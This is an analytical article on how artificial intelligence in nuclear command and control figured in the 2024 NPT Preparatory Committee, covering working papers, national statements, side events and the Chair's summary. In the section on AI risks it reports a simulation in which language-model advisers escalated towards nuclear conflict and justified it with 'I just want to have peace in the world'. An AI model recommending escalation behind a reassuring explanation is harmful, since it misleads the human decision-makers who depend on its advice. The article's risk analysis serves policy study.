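# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control at the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee

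## What was the 2024 meeting, and why would AI in nuclear command and control concern it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, are nuclear-weapon States under the treaty and have promised not to hand their weapons to anyone else. The others, the non-nuclear-weapon States, have promised not to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civil nuclear programmes. Diplomats speak of the treaty's three pillars: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The disarmament pillar is based on article VI, which obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty.

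Every five years or so, the parties hold a Review Conference, where they assess how the treaty is working and try to agree on a final document by consensus, meaning that nobody objects. The rules also allow a vote. Under rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the president must first defer any vote on substance for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of the participating states. In practice the parties stick to consensus, so a few governments, or even one, can block a document after weeks of drafting. In 2015 the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected language on a conference about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The pandemic delayed the next Review Conference to 2022, when Russia blocked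 the document over wording on Ukraine's control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, as Kuramitsu recounts in *States-Parties Prepare to Confront Challenges to NPT* (2024).

A Preparatory Committee (PrepCom) normally meets for ten working days in each of the three years before a Review Conference. It can draft the agenda and rules, divide subjects among the conference's committees, receive working papers and make recommendations. It can't amend the treaty or bind anyone. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page for the 2024 session, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Preparatory Committee*, the first two PrepComs should consider matters of substance, including "developments affecting the operation and purpose of the Treaty". The third must make every effort to produce agreed recommendations.

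The 2024 session was the second of three before the 2026 conference. It ran from 22 July to 2 August at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, and Akan Rakhmetullin, a deputy foreign minister of Kazakhstan, chaired it. *Meeting Works to Keep NPT Goals Alive* (Kuramitsu, 2024) puts attendance at 118 parties. There was little reason to expect an agreed text, since no PrepCom had adopted its chair's factual summary by consensus since 2002. This one didn't either, so Rakhmetullin issued his as a working paper.

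The NPT was negotiated in the 1960s and has no article on AI. The subject fits under the treaty's disarmament pillar as part of what diplomats call risk reduction, the idea that while nuclear weapons still exist, their owners should at least make accidental or mistaken use less likely. Such a mistake would probably start in the systems that warn of an attack, or in how people read them.

### From the sensor to the missile

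Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform a decision on nuclear use and carry the order. Specialists use the abbreviation NC3 when they include communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives an estimate of some 250 separate systems in the American version, on the ground, in the air and in space. Other states define the term differently. In China, it refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The steps below describe the US system because the United States publishes the most.

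Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). But the Cold War programs followed rules written by people, as Saltini explains in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025). Such programs behave predictably with the inputs their programmers foresaw and badly with anything else. Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image recognition, learns patterns from data instead. It handles far more varied material, but nobody can fully trace how it gets from an input to an answer.

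The nuclear command and control chain starts with satellites and radars that watch for missile launches. AI could identify objects in their data, steer the sensors, and spot launch preparations in satellite images. People still judge the results, but only those the software passes on to them.

The next step is assessment. The United States combines warning data from ground and space sensors in a system centred on the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Saltini writes that AI is attractive at this stage because it could vet possible launches before anyone informs political leaders, and perhaps tell one type of attack from another. Warning officers would still make decisions after that, followed by the president, who would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior commanders.

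Most planning of nuclear options happens long before a crisis. Military commands choose targets, the defense secretary approves the plans, and an aide carries a book of them in a suitcase called the "football". If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. AI could compare courses of action against the threat that sensors have detected, a use that Saltini says planners regard as particularly valuable. The president would still choose, but any person or system that ranked the options would be giving advice.

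Only the US president can decide to launch nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its briefing on launch authority. Advisers may give their views, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Using AI at this step would mean letting a machine give the order, and no nuclear-weapon State has announced a plan to do that. Saltini thinks the five nuclear-weapon States implicitly agree that people must make the final decision, but notes that not all of them have said so and that there is no simple way to verify it.

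The president identifies himself with codes from a card and sends the launch order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Rule-based programs already handled logistical planning for launch orders in the Cold War, and newer AI could move messages and data faster. US personnel who receive the order must follow it if it is legal and comes from a competent authority. If they doubted its legality, they would more likely consult others than refuse. At execution, computers have long handled targeting and guidance, and AI could improve both. Once a ballistic missile has launched, humans have no further decisions to make about it.

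It is hard to say how much of this exists today. Saltini admits that some speculation is inevitable because official documents are scarce. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey of official, technical and media reports, points to US uses such as diagnostics, maintenance, planning and testing, which are very different from a machine warning of an attack.

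### The minutes available

Under launch on warning, a president fires before the incoming warheads land, so every step from the first sensor reading to the launch has to happen while those warheads are in flight. US officials tend to say "launch under attack", meaning that several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find this label misleading, since the American missiles would still leave before anything had exploded.

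A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Andrew Brown, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, put the US launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 of the 30 minutes before a launch order, and the 28 seems too high because a land-based missile also needs time to get well away from its silo. A declassified 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019) put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. That would leave 23 minutes, or eight if the attack came from a nearby submarine, for detection, assessment and the conference call. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb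 the information, consider the options and decide.

A false alarm gives the president no more time to decide than a real attack does. Suppose the president has ten minutes, and the warning officers spend five of them trying to work out why one sensor shows missiles and another doesn't. If they still can't tell, the president has five minutes left to choose between firing, which could start a nuclear war over nothing, and waiting, which could mean losing the silo-based missiles if the attack is real. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and critics of prompt launch argue that acting on any of them would have caused a global nuclear war.

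Defenders of the option reply, reasonably, that the president doesn't have to use it. They add that submarines at sea might well survive a first strike, bombers can take off early, and a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as a surprise all-out attack. That last point seems right for quiet times but is weaker in a crisis, when everybody already expects an attack.

The best-known false alarm was Soviet. In September 1983 the partly automated early-warning system Oko malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Su and colleagues reasonably cite the case as a warning against relying on immature or poorly tested systems. It also matters that Petrov's reason came from his own view of how wars begin, not from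 the information on his screen.

Neighbouring states can have much less than thirty minutes to assess an attack. In May 2025, India struck Pakistan with BrahMos cruise missiles that used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

### How AI could change the odds

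An image-recognition model in an early-warning system can report a missile that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Because the model's output can't be fully explained, an officer with only a few minutes has little to check it against except other sensors. Models have improved a good deal since Saltini wrote about this in early 2025, so the general concern about reliability may become outdated. Su and colleagues report a more persistent concern, which is that there have been very few nuclear crises to train on, and a better model doesn't add to them. Developers can simulate attacks, but the simulations rest on someone's guess about what an attack looks like.

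Language models used as advisers raise a related worry. In a simulation that Saltini cites, five of them tended to escalate, and one justified its move towards nuclear conflict with the words "I just want to have peace in the world". The simulation put 2023 models in an artificial game, so the result is weak evidence about what a military would field in 2026, but it does show that a model can give a pleasant explanation for a terrible recommendation.

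The people reading the output can also make mistakes. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without really examining them, to the point where, as Su and colleagues describe it, operators mistake those suggestions for their own independent judgement. Users develop this habit when a system is right for years. Too little trust is also a problem, because an officer who has stopped believing the system may dismiss a correct warning. Both problems can occur even when the AI works properly, so better engineering alone won't remove them.

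AI that sorts sensor data faster might detect an attack earlier and leave everyone more time to check it. But SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that automated capabilities push decision makers towards faster reactions, with more room for miscalculation. Whether faster detection gives the president more time to think depends on procedure and on whether the other side has sped up too.

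AI also gives attackers new ways to compromise nuclear command and control. Someone who corrupts a model's training data can skew its later outputs, and the tampering is hard to notice because the model is opaque.

The remaining danger can arise even without AI in command and control. Nuclear-armed states rely on being able to hit back after a first strike, largely with submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy can't find. If AI can analyse enough sensor data to find them, a government may fear losing its forces before it can use them. A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, raised this concern about American submarines and argued for mobile land-based missiles as a supplement. Chinese researchers have the same fear about China's mobile launchers. Fear alone can push a state towards more weapons or towards launch on warning, whether or not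 the AI works. Su and colleagues add that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning systems that states are building for launch on warning.

There are serious arguments that AI could lower the risk, and some come from China. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University which argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders credible information when they distrust each other and can't guess each other's intentions. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would also reduce misjudgements. If Oko had been better at detecting its own errors, Petrov would not have faced a false alarm. Saltini sees the most benefit in training and war games, where an implausible scenario does no harm, and in narrow tasks with a backup system and human oversight. Those conditions are easier to meet for a tool that analyses satellite images than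 for one that ranks responses during an attack.

### What a human decision leaves open

States that discuss AI and nuclear weapons have mostly settled on one assurance, that a human will decide. The 2022 pledge by the United States, the United Kingdom and France also covers actions critical to "informing" a decision, but Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define those actions. Saalman adds that the United States and China are unevenly open about their command and control, which makes it hard to tell at which stages human control would apply.

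Suppose a government uses AI in only the first three steps. One model flags a launch, another rates the attack as probably real, and a third ranks three responses. The president hears a summary, has eight minutes to decide, and picks the first option. A human made the decision, so the government has technically kept its word. Petrov could overrule his warning system because he had a reason to doubt it that didn't come from the system itself. This president might have one too, but would have to find it within eight minutes, without knowing which readings the software had discarded.

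## What did states say and propose about AI?

On 4 June 2024, seven weeks before the session opened, eleven non-nuclear-weapon States submitted the working paper *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (WP.16). They were Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico, Paraguay, San Marino and Thailand. The paper's first paragraph warns that automation and the integration of AI "have further heightened the potential for error and fast-tracked escalation". It also raises concerns about hypersonic missiles that shorten reaction times and hackers who break into systems. The paper doesn't explain how the errors would come about, or at which step between the sensor and the missile they would occur.

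Paragraph 19 of WP.16 lists 17 measures that states with nuclear weapons should take until the weapons are gone. AI isn't in any of them, and the closest is a measure to protect nuclear command and control from cyberthreats. That would help against an intruder who corrupts a model's training data, but not when a model misreads a radar track without anyone's interference.

This is partly because the measures are old. According to a footnote, they come from the 2016 report of a UN General Assembly working group on advancing disarmament negotiations. The sponsors also seem to have reused an earlier draft, since they ask for the measures to go into the final document of the tenth Review Conference, which ended without one in 2022. But the eleven states added seven measures in a separate section, including a call for Russia to return to New START, the treaty that limits US and Russian long-range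 nuclear weapons. They could have addressed AI there, but none of the seven measures does.

Some of the 2016 measures would reduce the danger from AI, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. Under one, states would end any dependence on launch on warning, and under another, they would conclude agreements to remove it from their operational settings. If a government has no plan to fire before incoming warheads land, a false alarm from a model no longer forces the president to decide in eight minutes. A third measure is a formal agreement to lower alert levels in measurable steps and within a fixed time. If crews needed hours to make a missile ready, there would be more time to discover that an alarm was false. Lower alert levels are also easier to check from outside than the software in a warning centre.

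These measures would do much less about AI used to find submarines and mobile launchers, and fear of such AI would make lower alert levels harder to negotiate.

### The other working papers

The New Agenda Coalition is a group of six states, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, that presses for faster disarmament. Its paper of 16 May, WP.2, *Failure by the nuclear-weapon States to progress their nuclear disarmament obligations* (2024), mentions AI twice. AI first appears, together with outer space and cyberspace, as one item in a list of fourteen dangerous developments. Later the coalition argues that such technologies could raise nuclear risks "in unexpected ways because of the additional complexity" they bring to deterrence. This concern differs from the one in WP.16, because a government that has to guess whether a rival's software can find its submarines may misjudge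 the rival even if all the software works.

The New Agenda Coalition doubted human judgement. Citing experts in several fields, it wrote that "humans are incapable of accurately assessing probabilities across complex systems" and pointed to the record of false alarms in early warning. It didn't connect this to AI, but if the coalition is right, a promise that a human will decide is less reassuring.

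None of the coalition's recommendations is about AI. It called on Russia and the United States to take their weapons off high alert "with immediate effect", which would give decision-makers more time, as the measures in WP.16 would. It also wanted the nuclear-weapon States to declassify their records of close calls. This would at least give outsiders more cases for judging warning systems.

The Stockholm Initiative is a group of fourteen states, including Germany, Japan, Sweden and the chair's country, Kazakhstan. Its paper *Stepping up efforts* (2024), numbered WP.13, recommends that all states hold "a structured dialogue" on how disruptive new technologies, including AI, affect nuclear risks and strategic stability. The dialogue would also cover cyberspace, outer space and ways to use new technologies to reduce risk.

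The Stockholm Initiative's proposal for an open dialogue was modest, and it named no forum, date or intended outcome. It was more specific about older tools such as hotlines and risk reduction centres, which it assigned to the nuclear-weapon States alone. But an open dialogue would include non-nuclear-weapon States in a discussion that nuclear-armed States otherwise hold only among themselves, if at all. In April 2025 the group devoted a full paper to the subject, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament*.

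Reaching Critical Will, a civil-society project that archives disarmament meetings, lists 44 papers in *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2024). None of their titles mentions AI or emerging technology. The Non-Aligned parties, a large group of mostly developing countries, called their WP.22 "Nuclear disarmament", and China called its WP.35 "Nuclear arms control". The titles are a poor guide to content, though, because three of the papers do raise AI.

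### What delegates said in the plenary

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2024) lists more than a hundred speakers in the opening and general debate and 58 more statements on disarmament.

The Holy See, a party to the NPT, raised concerns about autonomy in nuclear weapons systems on 23 July but did not use the words "artificial intelligence". Archbishop Ettore Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*, said that cyber technologies make command and control, early warning and launch systems vulnerable, which he found "particularly worrisome" where nuclear weapons systems have "autonomous components". He also said that new delivery systems shorten the time for a decision and so make nuclear use more likely. He called for negotiations on limits to all nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, but made no proposal about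 autonomy in these systems.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, also addressed AI that day, in the session for civil society. ICAN (2024) told the delegates that the decision whether to use nuclear weapons "doesn't need artificial intelligence", because the answer, as a matter of common sense, must always be no. It objected that AI-assisted information gathering could cut the time available and leave the world seconds from catastrophe instead of minutes. This concern is fair if governments use the speed to act faster, though they could also use it to spend longer checking a warning.

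Other delegations talked about nuclear risk at length without mentioning AI. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (2024), a group of twelve states including Australia, Japan, Nigeria and Türkiye, said on 22 July that states must act to reduce the risk of nuclear use for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It proposed transparency, standard reporting forms and the return of New START.

Several speakers distrusted risk reduction as an approach. On the opening day the New Agenda Coalition (2024) agreed that nuclear dangers urgently needed to be reduced but said the approach had left it with "significant questions". New Zealand's ambassador, Lucy Duncan (2024), explained the concern on 25 July in *2024 Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties*. She accepted that risk reduction can usefully supplement disarmament but warned against a "risk 'management' mentality"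 that replaces it. Iran's ambassador, Ali Bahreini (2024), was harsher. In *Statement By Ambassador Ali Bahreini*, delivered the same day, he accused NATO's nuclear-weapon States of shifting the review "from disarmament to risk reduction" to keep the status quo. Neither ambassador mentioned AI, but any proposal on AI in command and control would count as risk reduction and would face the same objection.

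### The pledge by three nuclear-weapon States

Three of the five nuclear-weapon States had already promised to keep humans involved. In a joint paper at the August 2022 Review Conference, the United States, the United Kingdom and France undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...". The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, quotes the pledge in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

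"Informing" is the most ambitious word in the pledge because it extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that come before it. But the pledge commits states to human involvement without banning AI, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

The national versions of the promise differ. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States applied it to presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it also covers ending a nuclear war. The British version is looser. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, the UK promised that "human political control" of its nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which would presumably allow a prime minister to decide on the basis of a machine's assessment.

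The phrase "human in the loop" is borrowed from discussions of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, quoted by the Arms Control Association, covers a weapon that needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act alone and the person can only stop it. This distinction is useful for drones but much harder to apply to early warning, where the system doesn't attack anything and may cause harm by leaving something out of a summary.

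### What the United States asked of the others

On 25 July Alexandra Bell, the deputy assistant secretary of state for nuclear affairs, spoke at a side event organised by Germany and the European Leadership Network, a think tank. In her *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2024), she repeated the 2022 pledge and called it essential to draw "this clear red line" on AI and automation. She said the United States had encouraged China and Russia to do the same.

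Bell also saw benefits in AI, which she said could help verify arms control or provide "high-quality information to decision makers". The second use falls under what the pledge calls "informing", so her red line must allow AI there as long as people stay involved. She didn't say how much involvement would be enough.

She then described four proposals that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had made in 2023 for the P5 process, the talks among the five nuclear-weapon States:

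- crisis communication channels among the five capitals
- a formal system in which all five notify each other of missile launches
- a commitment to openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets
- a human in the loop for the command and control of nuclear weapons

Only the last is about AI, but the first two would help with the same problem. If a warning system reported a launch, a president could check whether the other side had announced a test, or telephone them. The third might show where in the chain a government uses AI, although budgets and doctrine seldom include that much detail.

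Bell said of the four proposals, "Unfortunately, consensus has not been reached." She promised to keep trying and urged Russia and China to be more constructive. She didn't say who had objected to which proposal, so her remarks don't show that the AI commitment was the obstacle.

The British statements contained even less on the subject. In the general debate on 23 July, Stephen Lillie said in *Second Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Review Conference* that efforts to reduce "nuclear risk and miscalculation" matter most when tension is greatest, and he reaffirmed support for the P5 process. He didn't mention AI or the pledge. Two days later, in the disarmament debate, David Riley said the UK would build on working papers it had submitted in 2022, alone and with partners. He spoke about verification, irreversibility and transparency but didn't bring up human control.

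In 2022, France made the same written commitment to human control as its two allies. According to Reaching Critical Will's list, it submitted four papers of its own to the 2024 session, three on nuclear energy and safety and one on the nuclear test ban treaty. So none of the three governments made human control the subject of a working paper that year.

### China

On 24 June, a month before the session, Tarun Chhabra, the technology director at the White House National Security Council, told a conference that China did not agree with the American position that no autonomous system should be "getting near any decision" on a nuclear launch (The Washington Times, 2024). China had rejected this limit in talks with the United States in Geneva in May.

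Chhabra gave only one side's account of a closed meeting and did not say why China refused to accept the American formula. China may have objected to the wording or to the United States setting the terms, so its refusal isn't evidence that it wants machines to launch its missiles. At the same conference, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell named AI as one of the nuclear subjects that China might be willing to discuss. Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when he met Biden in November 2024.

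China's statement in the PrepCom general debate on 23 July, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (2024), didn't mention AI. Sun wanted the five nuclear-weapon States to reduce strategic risks through a treaty or political statement on "mutual no-first-use of nuclear weapons". He said the two countries with the largest arsenals should cut them much further before others joined in, because equal obligations for very unequal forces would be "unfair and unreasonable". He also argued that China's stable and predictable policy was itself "the most meaningful transparency".

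Sun also gave a reason for distrusting American offers of talks, saying China would not accept governments "claiming to be willing to have dialogue, while constantly taking negative actions" against its core interests. Three days later, in his *Statement on Nuclear Non-proliferation by Sun Xiaobo* (2024), he said that US medium-range missiles in the Philippines were "increasing the risks of miscalculation". Sun attributed this risk to the missiles' location, whereas American officials used the word "miscalculation" when discussing technology.

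### Russia

Russia rejected the framework that an AI commitment would have to fit into. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), delivered in the disarmament debate on 25 July, does not mention AI. The speaker accused the United States of trying to impose "unfair arms control and strategic risk reduction schemes" that benefit only Washington. He said that "strategic dialogue with the West remains pointless to Russia" until the United States and NATO gave up their "profoundly hostile anti-Russian policy".

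His reasons concerned the military balance: US nuclear weapons in Europe, planned deployments of shorter-range missiles, and the loss of earlier arms control agreements, which he blamed on Washington. He also opposed "compartmentalized" work on transparency and verification, arguing that such sensitive matters belong in negotiations on specific agreements. The same objection could apply to a promise about AI in command and control, particularly if anyone wanted to verify it.

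Russia said it was taking its own steps to reduce nuclear danger, such as keeping to the numerical limits of New START. It could also have made a unilateral promise on human control, as the UK did in June 2022. Outsiders have had reason to want one since the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system that could launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders were dead or incapacitated. According to The Washington Times, the system is reportedly still in use.

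### Where the positions collided

All sides agreed that the nuclear-weapon States had to act, but they disagreed on who should act first. The United States wanted all five to accept the same rule on human control. China said the two largest nuclear powers had the main duty, and Russia wanted the United States and NATO to change their policies before it would talk. WP.16 addressed all "States possessing nuclear weapons", which covers the four outside the treaty. Including them is sensible for AI, given how little warning time India and Pakistan have.

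Bell, speaking for the United States, saw "significant value in joint statements and commitments" because they can give assurance about how states adopt a technology. She also contrasted the actions of the three Western powers, which she described as responsible, with the record of China and Russia. The New Agenda Coalition had rejected this distinction in May. It held that there is no responsible way to possess nuclear weapons and that measures to manage the risk can't work forever.

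A pledge on human control has some value even without verification, because it gives officers and officials a standard to cite if someone proposes automating a step, and gives other governments grounds for complaint. But neither adversaries nor non-nuclear-weapon States can check whether it is being kept. China's no-first-use proposal has a similar weakness, since Sun gave no way to verify it. WP.16 partly addressed the problem by proposing that states report regularly on what they do to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. A government could describe its limits on AI in those reports, although no one specifically asked for that.

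The hardest disagreement was over whether states can deal with a risk like AI separately from disarmament. The Stockholm Initiative thought they could, as long as risk reduction remained "a complement" to disarmament. Critics such as Bahreini thought it had already become a substitute. The critics have a point, because a nuclear power can promise to keep a human in the loop without giving up any warheads, and then report the promise as progress. That is a reason not to count the promise as disarmament, but it is not a good reason to refuse it, because a false alarm could start a war long before anyone finishes disarming.

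Russia insisted that states should discuss nuclear disarmament only within "the general context" of international security, while the New Agenda Coalition wanted them to "firewall" nuclear talks from their other disputes. Under Russia's approach, even one sentence about AI would have to wait until NATO changed its policy. China was more flexible. It was about to take over as coordinator of the P5 process, and Sun said it was willing to improve communication among the five.

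## Where was AI discussed in detail, and what entered the official record?

The detailed discussions of AI took place at side events, which governments and institutes hold around the formal meetings and which are not part of the committee's proceedings. The first was on 22 July, the opening day, when IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, held an event on AI and nuclear decision-making. About 80 people attended, according to IFSH's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Susanne Riegraf, Germany's deputy commissioner for disarmament and arms control, welcomed the audience. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network (ELN) then outlined what is known about AI in nuclear command and control and what the nuclear-weapon States appear to be planning. Wilfred Wan of SIPRI assessed the consequences for security, and Jana Baldus of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt reviewed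 the forums where states could negotiate limits. IFSH reported the speakers' topics but not their conclusions.

The German Foreign Office also sponsored the second event, at which the European Leadership Network (ELN) presented a framework for checking how new technologies affect nuclear decisions. The panelists were Alexandra Bell, Daniel Kooij of the Dutch foreign ministry and Rishi Paul, one of the framework's two authors. According to *The ELN at the 2024 NPT PrepCom* (ELN, 2024), representatives of all five nuclear-weapon States were in the packed room, so Russian and Chinese officials were present for the American case for human control. Kooij supported a wider dialogue on the subject. Bell mentioned that the United States was conducting a "fail-safe" review of its own command and control.

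This event seems more likely to have taken place on 23 July than on 25 July, the date the State Department gave for Bell's remarks. The advance notice from the European Leadership Network (2024) gave Tuesday 23 July, and the network's later account also places the event on the day after Monday 22 July.

### How the ELN framework works

Most studies look at one technology at a time. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) examine six together: AI, autonomous weapons and drones, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations, deepfakes and quantum technologies. They left out hypersonic missiles, which had worried the sponsors of WP.16, partly because some ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speeds.

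They combine the six because the effects can build on each other. Suppose hackers feed false data to a warning model while a deepfake shows a rival leader announcing an attack. Officers would have two false signals that seem to confirm each other, and a study of either technology alone would miss that.

A government using the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) starts with a list of risks, grouped under 14 headings at three levels. Technology-inherent risks, such as malfunctions, come from the system itself. Operational risks, such as overreliance, come from the people who use it. Strategic risks concern relations between states; for example, rivalry can push governments to deploy systems before testing them properly. A risk at one level can cause another at the next.

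Each risk comes with "guardrails", the things a state should do about it. There are four types: assessments, training, best practices and public pledges. Each guardrail has open-ended questions that officials answer for themselves to check whether they are following it.

The first guardrail against malfunction is a regular technology assessment as part of national defence reviews. The second is to use a system only in applications where it has been thoroughly tested. The third is a fail-safe review of the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, the command system and the warning sensors. The fourth combines human control with backups, including parallel systems, procedures for manual intervention and spare channels for critical alerts. The fifth is a public pledge by the state to keep such systems out of nuclear command and control unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy".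 The questions that follow cover, for example, which functions need a backup and how the findings of one fail-safe review feed into the next.

The entry on overreliance covers officers who stop questioning the machine. It includes the question of whether the state has measurable signs of this, such as patterns in operators' behaviour or decisions. The state should also pledge to put human oversight first, audit automated tasks and hold individuals responsible for errors. This is more useful than a promise only that a human will decide, because it gives an auditor something to check. For example, if a warning crew had accepted all of a model's last thousand assessments, an auditor would have reason to examine the crew's part in the decisions.

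Bianco and Paul meant the framework's guardrails for discussions with the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and its questions for states less willing to accept guardrails. They designed the framework so that a government can apply it immediately without negotiating with anyone, which is sensible given that Russia was calling strategic dialogue with the West pointless. But this also means that nobody outside the government has to see its answers, and the framework does not define what counts as an adequate answer.

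Some of the wording is also loose. The backup guardrail calls for a "relevant level" of human control without defining it. The word "transparent" in the pledge on malfunction is a bigger problem. If it means that people can trace how a system reaches its output, the pledge rules out any use of deep learning in nuclear command and control. Under a weaker meaning, each government can decide that its own system qualifies.

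The report's proposals for the NPT were more concrete. Bianco and Paul wanted the parties to adopt a joint statement recognising the combined risks of these technologies and to set up a working group co-chaired by a nuclear-weapon State and a non-nuclear-weapon State. They also wanted the P5 process to discuss the subject, and the Stockholm Initiative to study which of the risks belong in fail-safe reviews by all five nuclear-weapon States. They said these measures would leave deterrence intact, which may reassure nuclear planners but would be unlikely to appeal to the New Agenda Coalition.

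### Two drafts in two days

Near the end of the session, on the evening of 31 July, the secretariat circulated the Chair's draft factual summary, numbered CRP.2. The Palais des Nations was closed the next day, so Rakhmetullin consulted each regional group separately and collected written comments. His revision, CRP.2/Rev.1, went out early on 2 August. The committee met to discuss it from 11.15 a.m. to 1.20 p.m. that day, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024).

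Eighteen delegations spoke and none mentioned AI. The main dispute was over disarmament. Egypt's delegate, Hassan, described a pattern from past Review Conferences, in which the first draft reflects the majority and the second gives way to pressure from the nuclear-weapon States. In the first draft, for instance, states with the largest arsenals "were encouraged to take special responsibility", but in the second only "some States parties" called on them to do so. Hassan noted that the paragraphs on non-proliferation still used "States parties" without such a qualifier.

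Brazil complained that the revision quoted individual nuclear-weapon States verbatim but left out crucial parts of Brazil's contributions. Mexico regretted that the text now included the view that nuclear deterrence promotes peace, and argued that the Chair would have seen how much support each paragraph had if States had formally debated the first draft. Iran said the revision mainly served the Western nuclear-weapon States and called it "totally unacceptable".

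Austria and China objected to how the Chair counted the states that had expressed a view. Austria's delegate, Kmentt, said that points attributed to "some States" in one paragraph had come from a single state. China's Shen Jian said that another paragraph attributed to "one State party" a view he remembered many states expressing.

Acheson (2024) wrote in *Escaping the Shallows, Leading on to Abolition*, a commentary for Reaching Critical Will, that the nuclear-armed states seemed happy with the weight the revised text gave their positions. That may be true of the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which didn't speak at the meeting. But Russia wanted a paragraph deleted, and China listed several of its positions that were missing.

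Rakhmetullin concluded that the revision would not get consensus and said he would issue a summary under his sole authority. Brazil had urged him not to work from the revised text, and Egypt, Mexico and New Zealand had asked him to return to the first draft if the revision failed to get consensus. He seems to have kept the revision anyway. The paragraphs that delegates criticised by number reappear in the final version, most of them numbered one higher because he had added a disclaimer at the start. The final version also still attributes to "one State party" the view that Shen Jian wanted credited to many states.

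Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists both drafts. Given the shift in paragraph numbering, the sentence on AI would have been in paragraph 22 of the revision. It is unclear from the closing debate whether the first draft already included this sentence, or whether the Chair had at first attributed it to the parties as a whole.

### One sentence in 152 paragraphs

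The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (WP.44, 5 August 2024) has 152 paragraphs, and AI appears in one sentence of paragraph 23. In that sentence, "some States parties" support further risk-reduction work by the nuclear-weapon States, including work to limit how far new technologies such as AI and offensive cyber tools could "multiply nuclear risks".

The preceding sentence recalls the 2016 UN working group from which WP.16 took its list of measures, so the "some" probably included the sponsors of WP.16. But paragraph 23 is narrower than what states had proposed. It concerns only the five nuclear-armed states inside the treaty, while WP.16 also addressed the four outside it. The summary omits the Stockholm Initiative's idea of a dialogue open to all states. It also doesn't mention human control or the pledge three nuclear-weapon States had made about it.

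Two other paragraphs refer more broadly to new technologies. In paragraph 16, some parties want the debate on deterrence to focus more on its risks, including "the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies". In paragraph 40, some call on the nuclear-weapon States to refrain from using new technologies to upgrade their weapon systems. Taken literally, that call could cover AI in a warning centre, but the paragraph is about nuclear testing.

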